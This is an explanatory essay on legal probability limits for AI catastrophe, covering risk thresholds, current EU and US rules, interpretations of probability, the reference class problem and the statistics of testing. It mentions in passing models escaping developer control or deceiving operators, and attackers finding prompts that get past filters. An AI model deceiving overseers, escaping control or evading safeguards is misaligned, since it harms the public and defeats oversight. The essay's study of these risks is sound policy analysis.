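# Can the law set a maximum probability of AI catastrophe and check that it is met?

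## What would a legal limit on the probability of AI catastrophe have to say?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense and release to very large numbers of users. Researchers and governments worry that such a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers mostly decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. One proposal would restrict that choice with a *probability limit*, a legal requirement that the probability of a defined catastrophe stay below a stated number, such as one in a million. The developer would estimate the probability before release, and a regulator would compare the estimate with the limit. A model that exceeded the limit would stay off the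 market until better safeguards lowered the estimate. The probability would then be a *compliance quantity*, a quantity that a regulator uses to decide whether a developer has obeyed the rule.

Regulators and companies already use other thresholds for AI, which are easy to confuse with a probability limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts them by what they measure. A *compute threshold* counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model; the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ of them. A *capability threshold* states what a model can do, such as give useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* states a likelihood and a severity of harm, and a probability limit is a risk threshold with the force of law. The terms are not always used this way, and OpenAI's 2023 safety framework gave the name "risk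 thresholds" to what were really capability thresholds. Compute is a rough proxy for capability, and capability is a better but still imperfect proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. But risk is the hardest of the three to measure, because a developer can count operations from its own records and test capabilities in a laboratory but has to infer risk. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute as a first filter and capabilities as the main trigger for safeguards, and they call risk the ideal but immature measure.

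### The numbers on offer

The best-known number comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, though he had not yet proposed it in 2023. That year, Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, told a US Senate forum that developers should have to demonstrate safety to regulators before release, as makers of aircraft and medicines do. But he thought "safe" was too ill-defined to serve as a requirement. He proposed instead that a system be pulled from the market if it crossed any of a set of red lines, such as replicating itself or breaking into other computers.

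In a statement printed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), a report card on AI companies, Stuart Russell asked for proof that developers can reduce the annual risk of losing control of superhuman AI to one in a hundred million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". That month he also applied the figure to human extinction. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his testimony of 2 December 2025 in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, in which he used the background risk from asteroids as a benchmark and said humanity would accept a level "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable.

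Loss of control and extinction are different events. Capping the probability of loss of control at 10⁻⁸ a year is stricter than capping extinction at the same level, unless loss of control nearly always ends in extinction. Russell may believe something close to that (he adds in the index that after such a loss humanity's survival is out of its own hands), but a statute would have to make this explicit. The nuclear comparison is also uncertain. Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, a newspaper column on Russell's argument, gives the accepted risk of a reactor meltdown as one in a million a year, a hundred times higher than the figure in the index.

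Russell's number is the level of risk he thinks people should accept, but it comes with no method for estimating the risk from a given model. When counsel asked whether any scientifically reliable method exists for putting a percentage on extinction risk, he answered that it is very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He took the economist Daron Acemoglu's figure of 25 percent to be a best guess. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, he urges governments to set acceptable levels for each type of consequence. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, says companies must calculate the "Compton constant", his name for the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. He adds, in a newspaper report preserved in News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of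 super intelligence*, that feeling good about it is not enough.

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) start from a *risk tolerance*, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. They argue that regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process, and that developers should publish their own until regulators do. If severity can't be quantified, they accept, for now, a probability attached to a described scenario. Their example allows up to a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This probability is ten million times higher than Russell's, though it applies to a much milder event.

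A law would have to choose between limiting expected loss and limiting the probability of a given level of harm. "Probability times severity", taken literally, is an expected loss, and a one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths has the same expected loss as a thousand certain deaths. A probability limit instead pairs a severity with a cap on the chance of reaching it, as in the template that Campos and colleagues offer: less than an X percent chance of $Y million in damage per year. Koessler and colleagues report that regulators elsewhere often set several such pairs, so that they can treat an accident with a thousand deaths separately from one with ten.

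In the framework of Campos and colleagues, the tolerance applies indirectly, through test scores and safeguards. The developer writes out the steps by which a capability could lead to harm and has experts estimate each one. This adapts *probabilistic risk assessment*, which engineers use to estimate the probability of an accident by splitting it into steps and combining their probabilities. From the result, the developer derives a test score that signals danger and the level of safeguard that must accompany it. For instance, a panel might decide which hacking task a model would have to master before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large company by 10 percentage points. Fixing any two of the tolerance, test score and safeguard determines the third. An inspector would then check test scores and safeguards, and would rely on the experts' judgment of which score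 corresponds to which probability of harm.

### The case for a risk threshold, and against it

Koessler and colleagues give the fullest account of the arguments about risk thresholds. In favour, they point out that a risk threshold limits harm itself, which is what the public cares about, so it cannot mistakenly target a harmless capability. A company that sets separate capability thresholds for persuasion and autonomy may unknowingly tolerate very different amounts of danger from each, whereas expected deaths or dollars can be compared across both (though they concede that estimates alone would allow this, without any threshold). A threshold also ties the estimate to a decision, so nobody can ignore it. Because it leaves the choice of safeguards to the company, it does not freeze today's methods into law. Fixing the limit in advance also stops a company from seeing the result first and then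 deciding that it is acceptable.

They acknowledge a drawback to that last benefit. Once the limit is fixed, the motive for wishful reasoning shifts to the estimate. Estimating these risks involves enough judgment that a company could reach the figure it needs and make it look plausible. They suggest using outside assessors, or splitting the chain of events so that each assessor estimates a single step of, say, a biological attack and none of them controls the total. A regulator could also demand a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Even then, they think the regulator might have to produce its own estimate to know whether to believe the company's.

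Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Few incidents have occurred, so the figures must come from risk models and expert opinion. The events of most concern are rare and severe, and some may be of kinds that nobody has thought of. No single party has all the evidence, because companies know what their AI models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on who might want to misuse them. There are also difficulties of principle. A general-purpose technology has many consequences, and the law must say which of them a developer answers for. Somebody must also decide how much a life is worth, or how much weight to give people not yet born. Their reasonable reply to this last point is that companies already make those decisions implicitly each time they release a model.

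The difficulty of estimation matters most, since nearly every advantage on the other side depends on an estimate that deserves some trust. Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should for now *inform* decisions without *determining* them, mainly by helping to set capability thresholds. If an estimate exceeded a risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, but no ban would follow automatically. A binding probability limit is the kind of strict decision rule they advise against until estimates improve. It is doubtful that estimates have improved enough since 2024. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, still find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field.

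### What the rules require as of December 2026

None of the main frontier-AI rules in the European Union, California or New York contains a maximum probability. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and they can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code, a developer estimates the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but the estimate may be as loose as "moderate" or "unlikely". The developer then applies its own acceptance criteria, normally tiers of model capability, adds a safety margin, and proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose their own level of acceptable risk but must choose it beforehand. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California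 SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition gives no figure for likelihood, and the act requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing such risks, not to keep them below a particular level. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Its original version prohibited releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law drops the prohibition. At the federal level, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that the draft Great American AI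 Act largely keeps the states' definition. A bill drafted by Anthropic would let the government block a model that puts at least 50 people at risk of "imminent" serious harm or death, according to Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), but it also gives no figure for how likely the harm must be.

### What a complete limit must specify

A law requiring the probability of catastrophe to be below one in a million would also have to specify what counts as a catastrophe, what period the limit covers before it renews, and what baseline the probability is compared with.

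A legal limit would first have to define the catastrophe. People in the field use *p(doom)* for their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Published guesses go as high as 99.99 percent, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, and they may vary partly because people are estimating the probability of different events. A law needs an event that a court could recognise afterwards, such as SB 53's 50 casualties in a single incident. It also has to say how many routes to that event the limit covers. US rules for rocket launches used to cap three hazards separately at 30 in a million each, and now cap all three together at 100 in a million, which is about the same total. A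 lawmaker who applied the single-hazard figure to all three hazards combined would have accidentally made the rule three times stricter. The law also has to say where harm counts, and Koessler and colleagues suggest that for a service people use worldwide, the limit may have to cover harm anywhere.

Then the unit. A limit might apply per query, per deployment, per model, per year, or to the industry as a whole, and the same number means very different things in each case. Take a limit of 10⁻⁶ per deployment and suppose that all developers together make 1,000 deployments a year. The allowed risk is then

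1,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻³ per year,

and over 30 years the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − 10⁻³)³⁰ ≈ 0.03,

or about 3 percent. A figure that looked strict for one release permits an annual risk 100,000 times Russell's. To keep the whole industry within 10⁻⁸ a year, each of the 1,000 deployments would have to stay below 10⁻¹¹. Going down a level, a model that answers a billion queries over its life would have to average no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ per query to stay within 10⁻⁶ for the deployment. (Aviation shows the same effect from the other side: Campos and colleagues convert the US limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours into one per 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.)

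The 3 percent figure assumes that the deployments fail independently. If they share a hidden flaw, they would tend to fail together, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be smaller, though the catastrophe might be bigger. In the extreme case, where a single unknown fact determines whether all 30,000 deployments fail, the chance over 30 years is only one in a million. A per-deployment limit therefore leaves the total risk to society anywhere between one in a million and 3 percent. If every substantial update counts as a new deployment with its own allowance, a developer can also get ten times the allowance by releasing a model in ten instalments. An annual cap on the whole industry would prevent this, but somebody would then have to divide the allowance among competitors.

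A limit "per deployment" must also specify how long after release a catastrophe counts. Koessler and colleagues consider twelve months, which fits the business cycle, but note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period. A longer horizon covers more catastrophes, but the risk is harder to assess because the world in which people use the model will have changed. A model whose weights (the numerical parameters that make it work) are free to download cannot be recalled, and it is hard to say when its deployment ends.

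The probability of harm also depends on which safeguards the assessor assumes. The same model may be fairly safe behind its developer's interface, with filters and monitoring, but much more dangerous once someone steals the weights or a user trains it to stop refusing harmful requests. A limit that applies only to the model with its safeguards working leaves out these cases, which matter most. To cover them, the estimate must include the chance that somebody defeats the safeguards. The EU's chapter leans toward this wider scope, since its safety margin must allow for people circumventing or switching off safeguards and for the model becoming more capable after the assessment.

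Next, the law must specify how much of a catastrophe to attribute to the model. Lawyers usually start with the *but-for test*: would the harm have occurred without the model? Koessler and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because a widely used model contributes a little to an enormous number of events. They suggest that a limit might count only first-order effects, which would include harm to users and harm by malicious users but exclude, for example, harm to workers displaced by AI. SB 53 uses the phrase "materially contribute". Hard cases remain under either wording. For example, an attacker might consult two companies' models when either alone would have sufficed. Neither model would then meet the but-for test, because the attack would have gone ahead without it.

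The choice of baseline is closely tied to causation, because some catastrophes could happen without any AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance this year of a cyberattack with more than 50 deaths is 1 percent without a new model and 1.2 percent with it. A limit of 10⁻⁶ on the total probability would forbid every model, including harmless ones. So for risks that AI only worsens, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the *marginal risk*, the increase that the model causes, which is 0.2 percentage points here. They want this increase measured in absolute terms, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

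A limit on the increase in risk also has to specify a baseline, which could be a world without AI, today's world including rival models, or the world as it will be once rivals have released theirs. If ten companies release equivalent models one after another, and each measures its model against those already on the market, the first accounts for the whole 0.2-point increase and the other nine add nothing. If each also counts the models it expects from the rest, all ten can claim to add nothing. Koessler and colleagues warn of this situation, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. SB 53 contains a small baseline rule that avoids some of this problem. It disregards information that a model gives out if the same information is publicly accessible from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models.

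With all the parts filled in, a limit might read like this:

> In the twelve months after its release, the model must not add more than one in a million to the probability that a single incident, anywhere in the world, kills more than 50 people. This increase is measured against a world in which no foundation model is available, and it must allow for the chance that the model's safeguards fail.

A drafter could dispute each of those choices, but legislators routinely make choices like them. The word "probability" causes more difficulty.

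### What "probability" could mean

On the *frequentist reading*, a probability is the share of a long run of similar cases in which an event happens. A probability of one in a million means that if developers released a million similar models under similar conditions, about one release would end in catastrophe. The set of similar cases is the *reference class*, and the probability depends on which cases an assessor counts as similar. Since nobody can observe the whole long run, statisticians use a sample to calculate a bound on the probability. They state the bound with a *confidence level*, which is how often their method would give a correct bound if used repeatedly.

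On the *Bayesian reading*, a probability is a degree of belief, which its holder revises in the light of evidence according to Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here H is a hypothesis, such as "this model will contribute to a catastrophe", and E is new evidence, such as a clean set of test results. P(H) is the *prior*, the degree of belief before the evidence, and P(H | E) is the degree of belief afterwards. On this reading, one in a million describes how strongly somebody expects the event. This doesn't require a long run of cases, but the law would have to specify whose expectation counts.

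A probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Someone about to roll a fair die has *aleatory uncertainty*, which is due to chance and remains even when the exact odds are known. Someone who suspects that the die is loaded also has *epistemic uncertainty*, which is due to missing knowledge and which study could reduce. With a frontier model, whether a capable attacker tries it this year is plausibly a matter of chance, while whether it tends to deceive its operators is a fact about the model that perhaps nobody has found yet. A single figure can combine the two without showing how much comes from each. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a p(doom) of 10 percent can be laboratory shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while people outside hear it as they would a one-in-ten chance that their plane will crash.

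An assessor may also face *deep uncertainty*, also called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, in which the evidence does not support any single probability or nobody can list all the possible outcomes. The assessor might then give an *imprecise probability*, a range or set of probabilities, such as "between one in ten million and one in a thousand". A limit of one in a million falls inside that range, so the limit alone does not determine whether the developer has met it.

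A probability limit can fail because it is not well defined or because it is not checkable. It is *well defined* if its wording, together with the facts or a stated procedure, fixes one number. It is *checkable* if a competent second assessor with the same evidence would reach the same pass or fail verdict. A compute threshold does well on both, because the training records fix the number of operations and a second assessor would find roughly the same total. Some limits meet only one of these conditions. The share of a model's answers next year that will contain the word "Tuesday" is well defined, but two assessors could reasonably disagree today about whether it will stay below one in a thousand. Every assessor would agree that a pocket calculator passes a limit on the probability of catastrophe, even though nobody could say exactly what that probability is or which reading of probability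 applies.

Checking requires only that competent estimates fall on the same side of the limit, even if they differ on the number. Russell says that company heads put the risk from superhuman AI at one in ten, one in five or even one in three. All of these estimates are about ten million times his limit or more. An update to an existing chatbot is a harder case. One assessor might put the risk at 10⁻⁹ and another at 10⁻⁴, and if the limit were 10⁻⁶, the verdict would depend on which assessor the regulator had hired.

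## Does a single deployment have a frequency of catastrophe?

A frequency is counted over a series of cases, but a developer releases a particular model only once. If the probability in a legal limit were a frequency, two assessors who disagreed about a chatbot update could settle the matter by counting, without relying on either one's opinion.

The people who worked out the frequentist reading were well aware of this. John Venn, the Victorian logician better known for his diagrams, held that probability deals only with the averages of large numbers. Someone who wants to know whether John Smith will die within the year can't find out, Venn argued, and has to ask instead what proportion of men in Smith's circumstances die. Richard von Mises, in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a lecture of 1940, presented a mathematical theory built on the same idea. He starts from a *kollektiv*,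 or collective, which is an endless sequence of observations that meets two conditions. First, the relative frequency of each result must approach a limit, and that limit is the probability:

P(A) = lim (n → ∞) of n_A / n,

where n_A is the number of times that result A occurs in the first n observations. Second, the limit must stay the same in any subsequence that somebody picks out by a rule that uses only earlier results. This second condition expresses the fact that gambling systems don't work. A player who bets only after two losses wins as often as one who bets every time.

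Von Mises concluded that "in no case is a probability value attached to a single event by itself". He refused, for example, to apply the theory to whether Napoleon existed. On his definition, the probability that a particular release ends in catastrophe is undefined, which is a worse problem for a legislator than an unknown probability.

The philosopher C. D. Broad (1937), reviewing von Mises's work, agreed that von Mises's definition of probability makes it meaningless to ask for the probability that a particular Mr Smith, aged 40, will reach 41. But he noticed that von Mises had defended this by arguing that Smith belongs to many classes with different death rates, which is a separate problem. Broad was right to separate the two, because a lawmaker who rejected the definition and assigned a single case the frequency of a class would still have to choose the class.

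### One release, three classes

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that can find unknown flaws in software and has filters that block requests for help with attacks. The law requires the probability of an incident with more than 50 deaths to stay below one in a million.

An assessor could treat the model as one more software release. Software has contributed to disasters of this size. For example, flight-control software played a part in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, each of which killed more than 150 people. If, for illustration, there have been ten such disasters in a billion releases, the frequency is 10⁻⁸ and the model passes easily. Another assessor could compare the model only with other frontier models. Developers have released perhaps a few hundred, with no publicly known incident of this size. The observed frequency is zero, but a few hundred cases are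 far too few to distinguish one in a million from one in a thousand. A third assessor could compare it only with models that have the same capability and safeguards. That class has no record before the release, so there is no frequency to calculate.

This is the *reference class problem*, which Venn illustrated with invented survival rates. Of men aged 30, 98 in 100 live another year, of residents in India 90 in 100, and of men with cancer 20 in 100. A man of 30 with cancer who lives in India belongs to all three classes. Venn thought the problem mild when one class is contained in another, because the smaller class usually resembles the case more closely. It is more serious when classes only overlap. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures don't show whether it harms or helps English people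 with consumption. Most of us would guess that lungs matter more than birthplace, but Venn pointed out that this guess comes from medical knowledge, not from the two statistics. The model in the example also belongs to overlapping classes, such as models that can find software flaws and models behind a monitored interface. Even a good record for each class would not determine the frequency for models in both, and assessors have much less causal knowledge to draw on than Venn had about lungs.

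Yap, writing on how to teach probability, recommends von Mises's maxim that the collective, or reference class, must be defined before the probability. A statute could follow this maxim by naming the class. The limit would then be well defined, but every member of the class would be assigned the same probability. If the class were all software releases, a spreadsheet update and a model that can design pathogens would both be assigned 10⁻⁸, and the limit could never block one while allowing the other.

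### Giving the single case a probability anyway

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher and frequentist, still wanted to speak of the probability of a single case. He proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Venn had similarly advised narrowing the class until the loss in numbers outweighs the gain in similarity. Life insurers do roughly this, and it works because even a narrow class of policyholders contains thousands of people, some of whom die every year.

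Catastrophes are so rare that, for the model about to be released, the narrowest class with reliable statistics on them may be all software, or perhaps software in safety-critical machines. Either class ignores what the model can do, which is the reason for wanting a limit. Narrowing the class further doesn't help. *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence in law, argues that a class reduced to one member has lost the generality that made it useful. The rule also doesn't determine which class to use when two overlap and neither is narrower, as with Madeira. And since reliability is a matter of degree, a developer that wanted a low figure could argue for a broad class with plenty of data, and the regulator would have no statistical ground for refusing.

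Karl Popper preferred to change the definition of probability. He considered a long series of throws of a loaded die that lands on six a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. The fair die's throws belong to a series in which the frequency of sixes is about 1/4, yet Popper thought it obvious that each has a 1/6 probability of landing on six. He concluded that a probability is a *propensity*, a tendency of the physical set-up that generates the outcomes. A set-up can have a tendency even if it operates only once. A deployment could then have a propensity for catastrophe, just as a single atom of radium-226 has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of decaying this year.

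Physicists know a radium-226 atom's chance of decaying because all such atoms are alike and enormous numbers of them have been observed. A deployment's set-up includes the model, its safeguards, its users and the computer networks they can reach, and somebody has to decide which of these details to include when defining the propensity. If only repeatable features are included, the propensity changes with the choice of features, just as the frequency changed with the choice of class. Popper's later work included the whole situation. The set-up then occurs only once, so nobody could tell a propensity of 10⁻⁹ from one of 10⁻⁴ by counting outcomes. A limit on this kind of propensity might be well defined, but a second assessor would have no way to find the deployment's propensity.

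People also try to make sense of single-case probabilities by imagining the same deployment repeated a million times. The frequency of catastrophe then depends on what changes between repetitions. If nothing changes and the world is deterministic, every repetition ends the same way and the frequency is 0 or 1. But if one training run in a thousand produces a model with a hidden flaw that always leads to catastrophe, repeating the whole project, including training, gives a frequency of 10⁻³. Repeating only the release of the model the developer actually has gives 0 or 1, depending on whether that model has the flaw. Both are natural ways to understand "the same deployment again". Choosing between them means specifying what varies and how often, which already supplies the probability that the repetitions were meant to produce.

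Von Mises's infinite sequences are imaginary too, but they are better justified because they idealise real sequences, such as throws of a die, whose frequencies people have watched settle down. He compared them to the infinite straight lines of geometry, which idealise the finite lines that people draw. There is no such real sequence of catastrophic and harmless releases to idealise.

The most practical reply is to count something smaller than a deployment, as aviation regulators do with flight-hours. A popular model receives enough queries for its developer to measure how often the filters miss a request for attack code. Getting from that rate to a probability of catastrophe is simple only if every query carries the same risk, independently of the others. Suppose instead that a thousand of a billion queries come from one capable group planning an attack. Each of the thousand builds on earlier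 answers, and the group eventually succeeds or fails. The billion queries then provide roughly as much evidence about this kind of attack as a single trial. Once the deployment is over, a regulator could divide the number of catastrophes by the number of queries and get zero or about 10⁻⁹, but it needs the answer before release. Counting hours has a similar problem, because the danger may be concentrated in the week after somebody publishes a way around the filters.

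### Does turning Bayesian help?

The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argued that this problem affects Bayesians as well as frequentists. A Bayesian treats the probability as a degree of belief, and it seems that someone can have a degree of belief about one release without putting it in any class. But Hájek argued that the problem arises for every interpretation of probability that is informative enough to guide action. Under such an interpretation, the probability of an event depends on how somebody classifies the event or the evidence about it, and different classifications give different answers. Some interpretations avoid the problem, but only by leaving it unclear why anyone should act on the resulting number. Hájek calls them "no-theory" theories.

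The most permissive Bayesians ask only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. A coherent person may give catastrophe from the release a probability of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻² without choosing a reference class. This avoids the reference class problem, but a regulator has no reason to trust either figure. Stricter Bayesians also require beliefs to match known frequencies where there are any. They then have to choose between the frequency for software releases and the one for frontier models, as frequentists must.

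Doctors have had the same dispute about individual patients. Jonathan Fuller proposed that doctors treat a patient's probability as a degree of belief, partly to avoid such problems. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replied that this misses the real difficulty, which is deciding which objective considerations should shape the judgment. That seems right for AI models too, since two assessors can agree that they are reporting degrees of belief and still disagree about whether the record of ordinary software is relevant.

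Hájek's own solution is to make conditional probability basic. On this view there is no such thing as *the* probability of catastrophe, C. There is only a probability given some description:

P(C | a software release), P(C | a frontier model), P(C | a model with this capability and these safeguards).

These probabilities can all differ without contradicting each other, so we don't have to ask which is the true one. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because somebody still has to choose which of them to act on. A statute that refers only to "the probability of catastrophe" doesn't specify what that probability is conditional on. It could add "given the evidence in the developer's file", but then it would also have to specify whose reading of the file counts.

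The reference class problem is easier to manage when someone makes many predictions at once. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can then minimize the problem, though they can't solve it for an individual case. If two banks disagree about the default risk of 10,000 borrowers, the repayments will show which bank was further off. But if two assessors put the probability that one release causes a catastrophe within a year at 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁴, they will have only one outcome to check against. That outcome will almost certainly be a year without catastrophe, which both assessors expected, so it will do little to show who was closer.

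### Attackers and changing systems

Even a large class has a useful frequency only if the conditions behind the outcomes stay roughly the same. This is often true of AI systems in ordinary use. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give the example of a system that diagnoses a disease. Evaluators can use a random sample of its diagnoses to estimate how accurate it will be on cases outside the sample. The method suits diagnosis partly because patients don't choose their symptoms to fool the system.

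Attackers choose their inputs. An attacker might try a thousand prompts, find one that gets past the filters, and use it from then on. The success rate is zero before the discovery and close to one after it. Someone who counts only the attempts that follow a success therefore gets a far higher figure than someone who counts them all. Von Mises's second condition, which rules out successful gambling systems, forbids this. So when a developer hires people to attack its safeguards and reports their success rate, the figure applies to those people, with their skills and the hours they had. It may no longer apply once one of their methods is public.

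Some crimes still have a frequency even though criminals choose their targets. Insurers can price burglary, for example, because there are many burglars and many houses, and burglars' habits change slowly. Small AI-assisted frauds may be similar. Attacks that could kill more than 50 people are much rarer, and the few groups capable of them can pick whichever model suits them best. The frequency of catastrophe for one model would therefore depend partly on how well other developers guard their models.

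The systems also change faster than a track record can build up. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest simulated company network the institute has built. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised it, but its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra 11, with an unrelated fault stopping the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An assessor relying on GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have put the frequency of compromise for OpenAI's models at zero, and an average over the three models would describe none of them. The institute had not expected such fast progress, as Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports. These frequencies also apply to the test conditions,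 not to the public versions of the models. The models ran with their safeguards off and no security team watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains.

A model's name doesn't guarantee a stable class either. The AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on an earlier and easier network. A newer version under the same name succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, luck could explain that difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that success on the easy challenges in one suite rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra. Luck is a much less likely explanation for that increase.

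Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an estimate of the general pace, which the institute made in February 2026. The length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need, had been doubling every 4.7 months. Over a twelve-month limit that would be a factor of

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9,

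so a reference class made up of last year's models would be badly out of date. The trend is itself unstable, since three months earlier the institute had put the doubling time at eight months.

The surroundings also change, partly in response to the models. After the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The same model will get into fewer networks next year if organisations act on that advice, or more if attackers build better tools around it before they do.

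### Which events have a frequency

Some events in a deployment do have frequencies. These events happen many times under conditions that someone can hold fixed or that change slowly. Examples include how often a model breaks into a particular simulated network and what share of a fixed list of forbidden requests it answers. A filter's false alarm rate in ordinary conversations probably stays steady for weeks at a time. A law could cap any of these rates, and a second assessor could repeat the count.

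A deployment will contain at most one incident with more than 50 deaths, or very few, and whether one happens may depend on a handful of people who adapt to whatever they find. On von Mises's definition, such an incident has no probability. If a single case can be assigned the frequency of a class it belongs to, it has as many probabilities as there are classes, and the classes with enough data are the ones that least resemble the model. A frequentist regulator could still limit the rate of a countable event that can lead to catastrophe, such as a filter failure. But the regulator would need a reason other than the failure count to believe that a low rate of filter failures makes catastrophe unlikely.

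## How much failure-free operation would show that a limit is met?

Suppose a deployment did have a fixed rate of catastrophe, as a die has a fixed rate of sixes. A regulator could then run the system and count the catastrophes. The best record a developer could show would contain none, so the regulator would need to know how long such a record must be to show that the limit is met.

Let p be the probability of failure in one trial, and let the trials be independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. To get a 95 percent upper limit on p, a statistician discards every value of p under which so clean a record would turn up less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value left satisfies

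(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

and for large n this gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

To show that the catastrophe rate is below 10⁻⁶ per deployment-year (one deployment running for one year), developers would need about 3 million deployment-years without a catastrophe. With 1,000 deployments running at a time, that would take 3,000 years, and all the deployments would have to be similar enough to be counted together. A limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for one system. A single failure during that time would raise either total by more than half.

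The 95 percent describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system complies. If 1,000 developers each submitted a model whose rate was just above the limit, and each model completed the 3 million deployment-years, about 50 would pass by luck, and all 50 certificates would be wrong. If the 1,000 models were harmless instead, every certificate would be right. The confidence level is 95 percent in both cases, so a regulator can't use it alone to work out how likely a given certificate is to be correct. That also depends on how many bad models developers submit or, for a Bayesian, on the prior.

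The number of attempts a developer is allowed matters for the same reason. A developer whose model fails could make a cosmetic change and try again, with another 5 percent chance of passing by luck. After 14 attempts, it would more likely than not have passed at least once. A milder version of the problem arises when a tester watches the results come in and stops when they look good. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this milder problem with a running upper bound on the probability of encountering a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. With high probability, the bound holds at every point in the test, so the tester can safely stop as soon as it falls below the threshold.

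Ordinary AI safety tests are tiny by comparison. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. AdvBench, a public test set, has 520 prompts, so a perfect score on it gives a 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.57 percent, or 5,700 times 10⁻⁶. Kaur points out that a more discriminating test can provide far more evidence than a longer one. If a team of attackers would break 90 percent of unsafe models but only 10 percent of safe ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. But estimating those two percentages requires models already known to be safe or unsafe. If "safe" means a failure rate below 10⁻⁶, it is hard to see how any model could already be known to be safe.

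### Aircraft software and the shortage of evidence

Engineers faced this problem when computers took over flight controls and reactor protection. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what evidence could show, before a system entered service, that it met requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for civil aircraft or 10⁻¹² per hour for a processor on urban trains.

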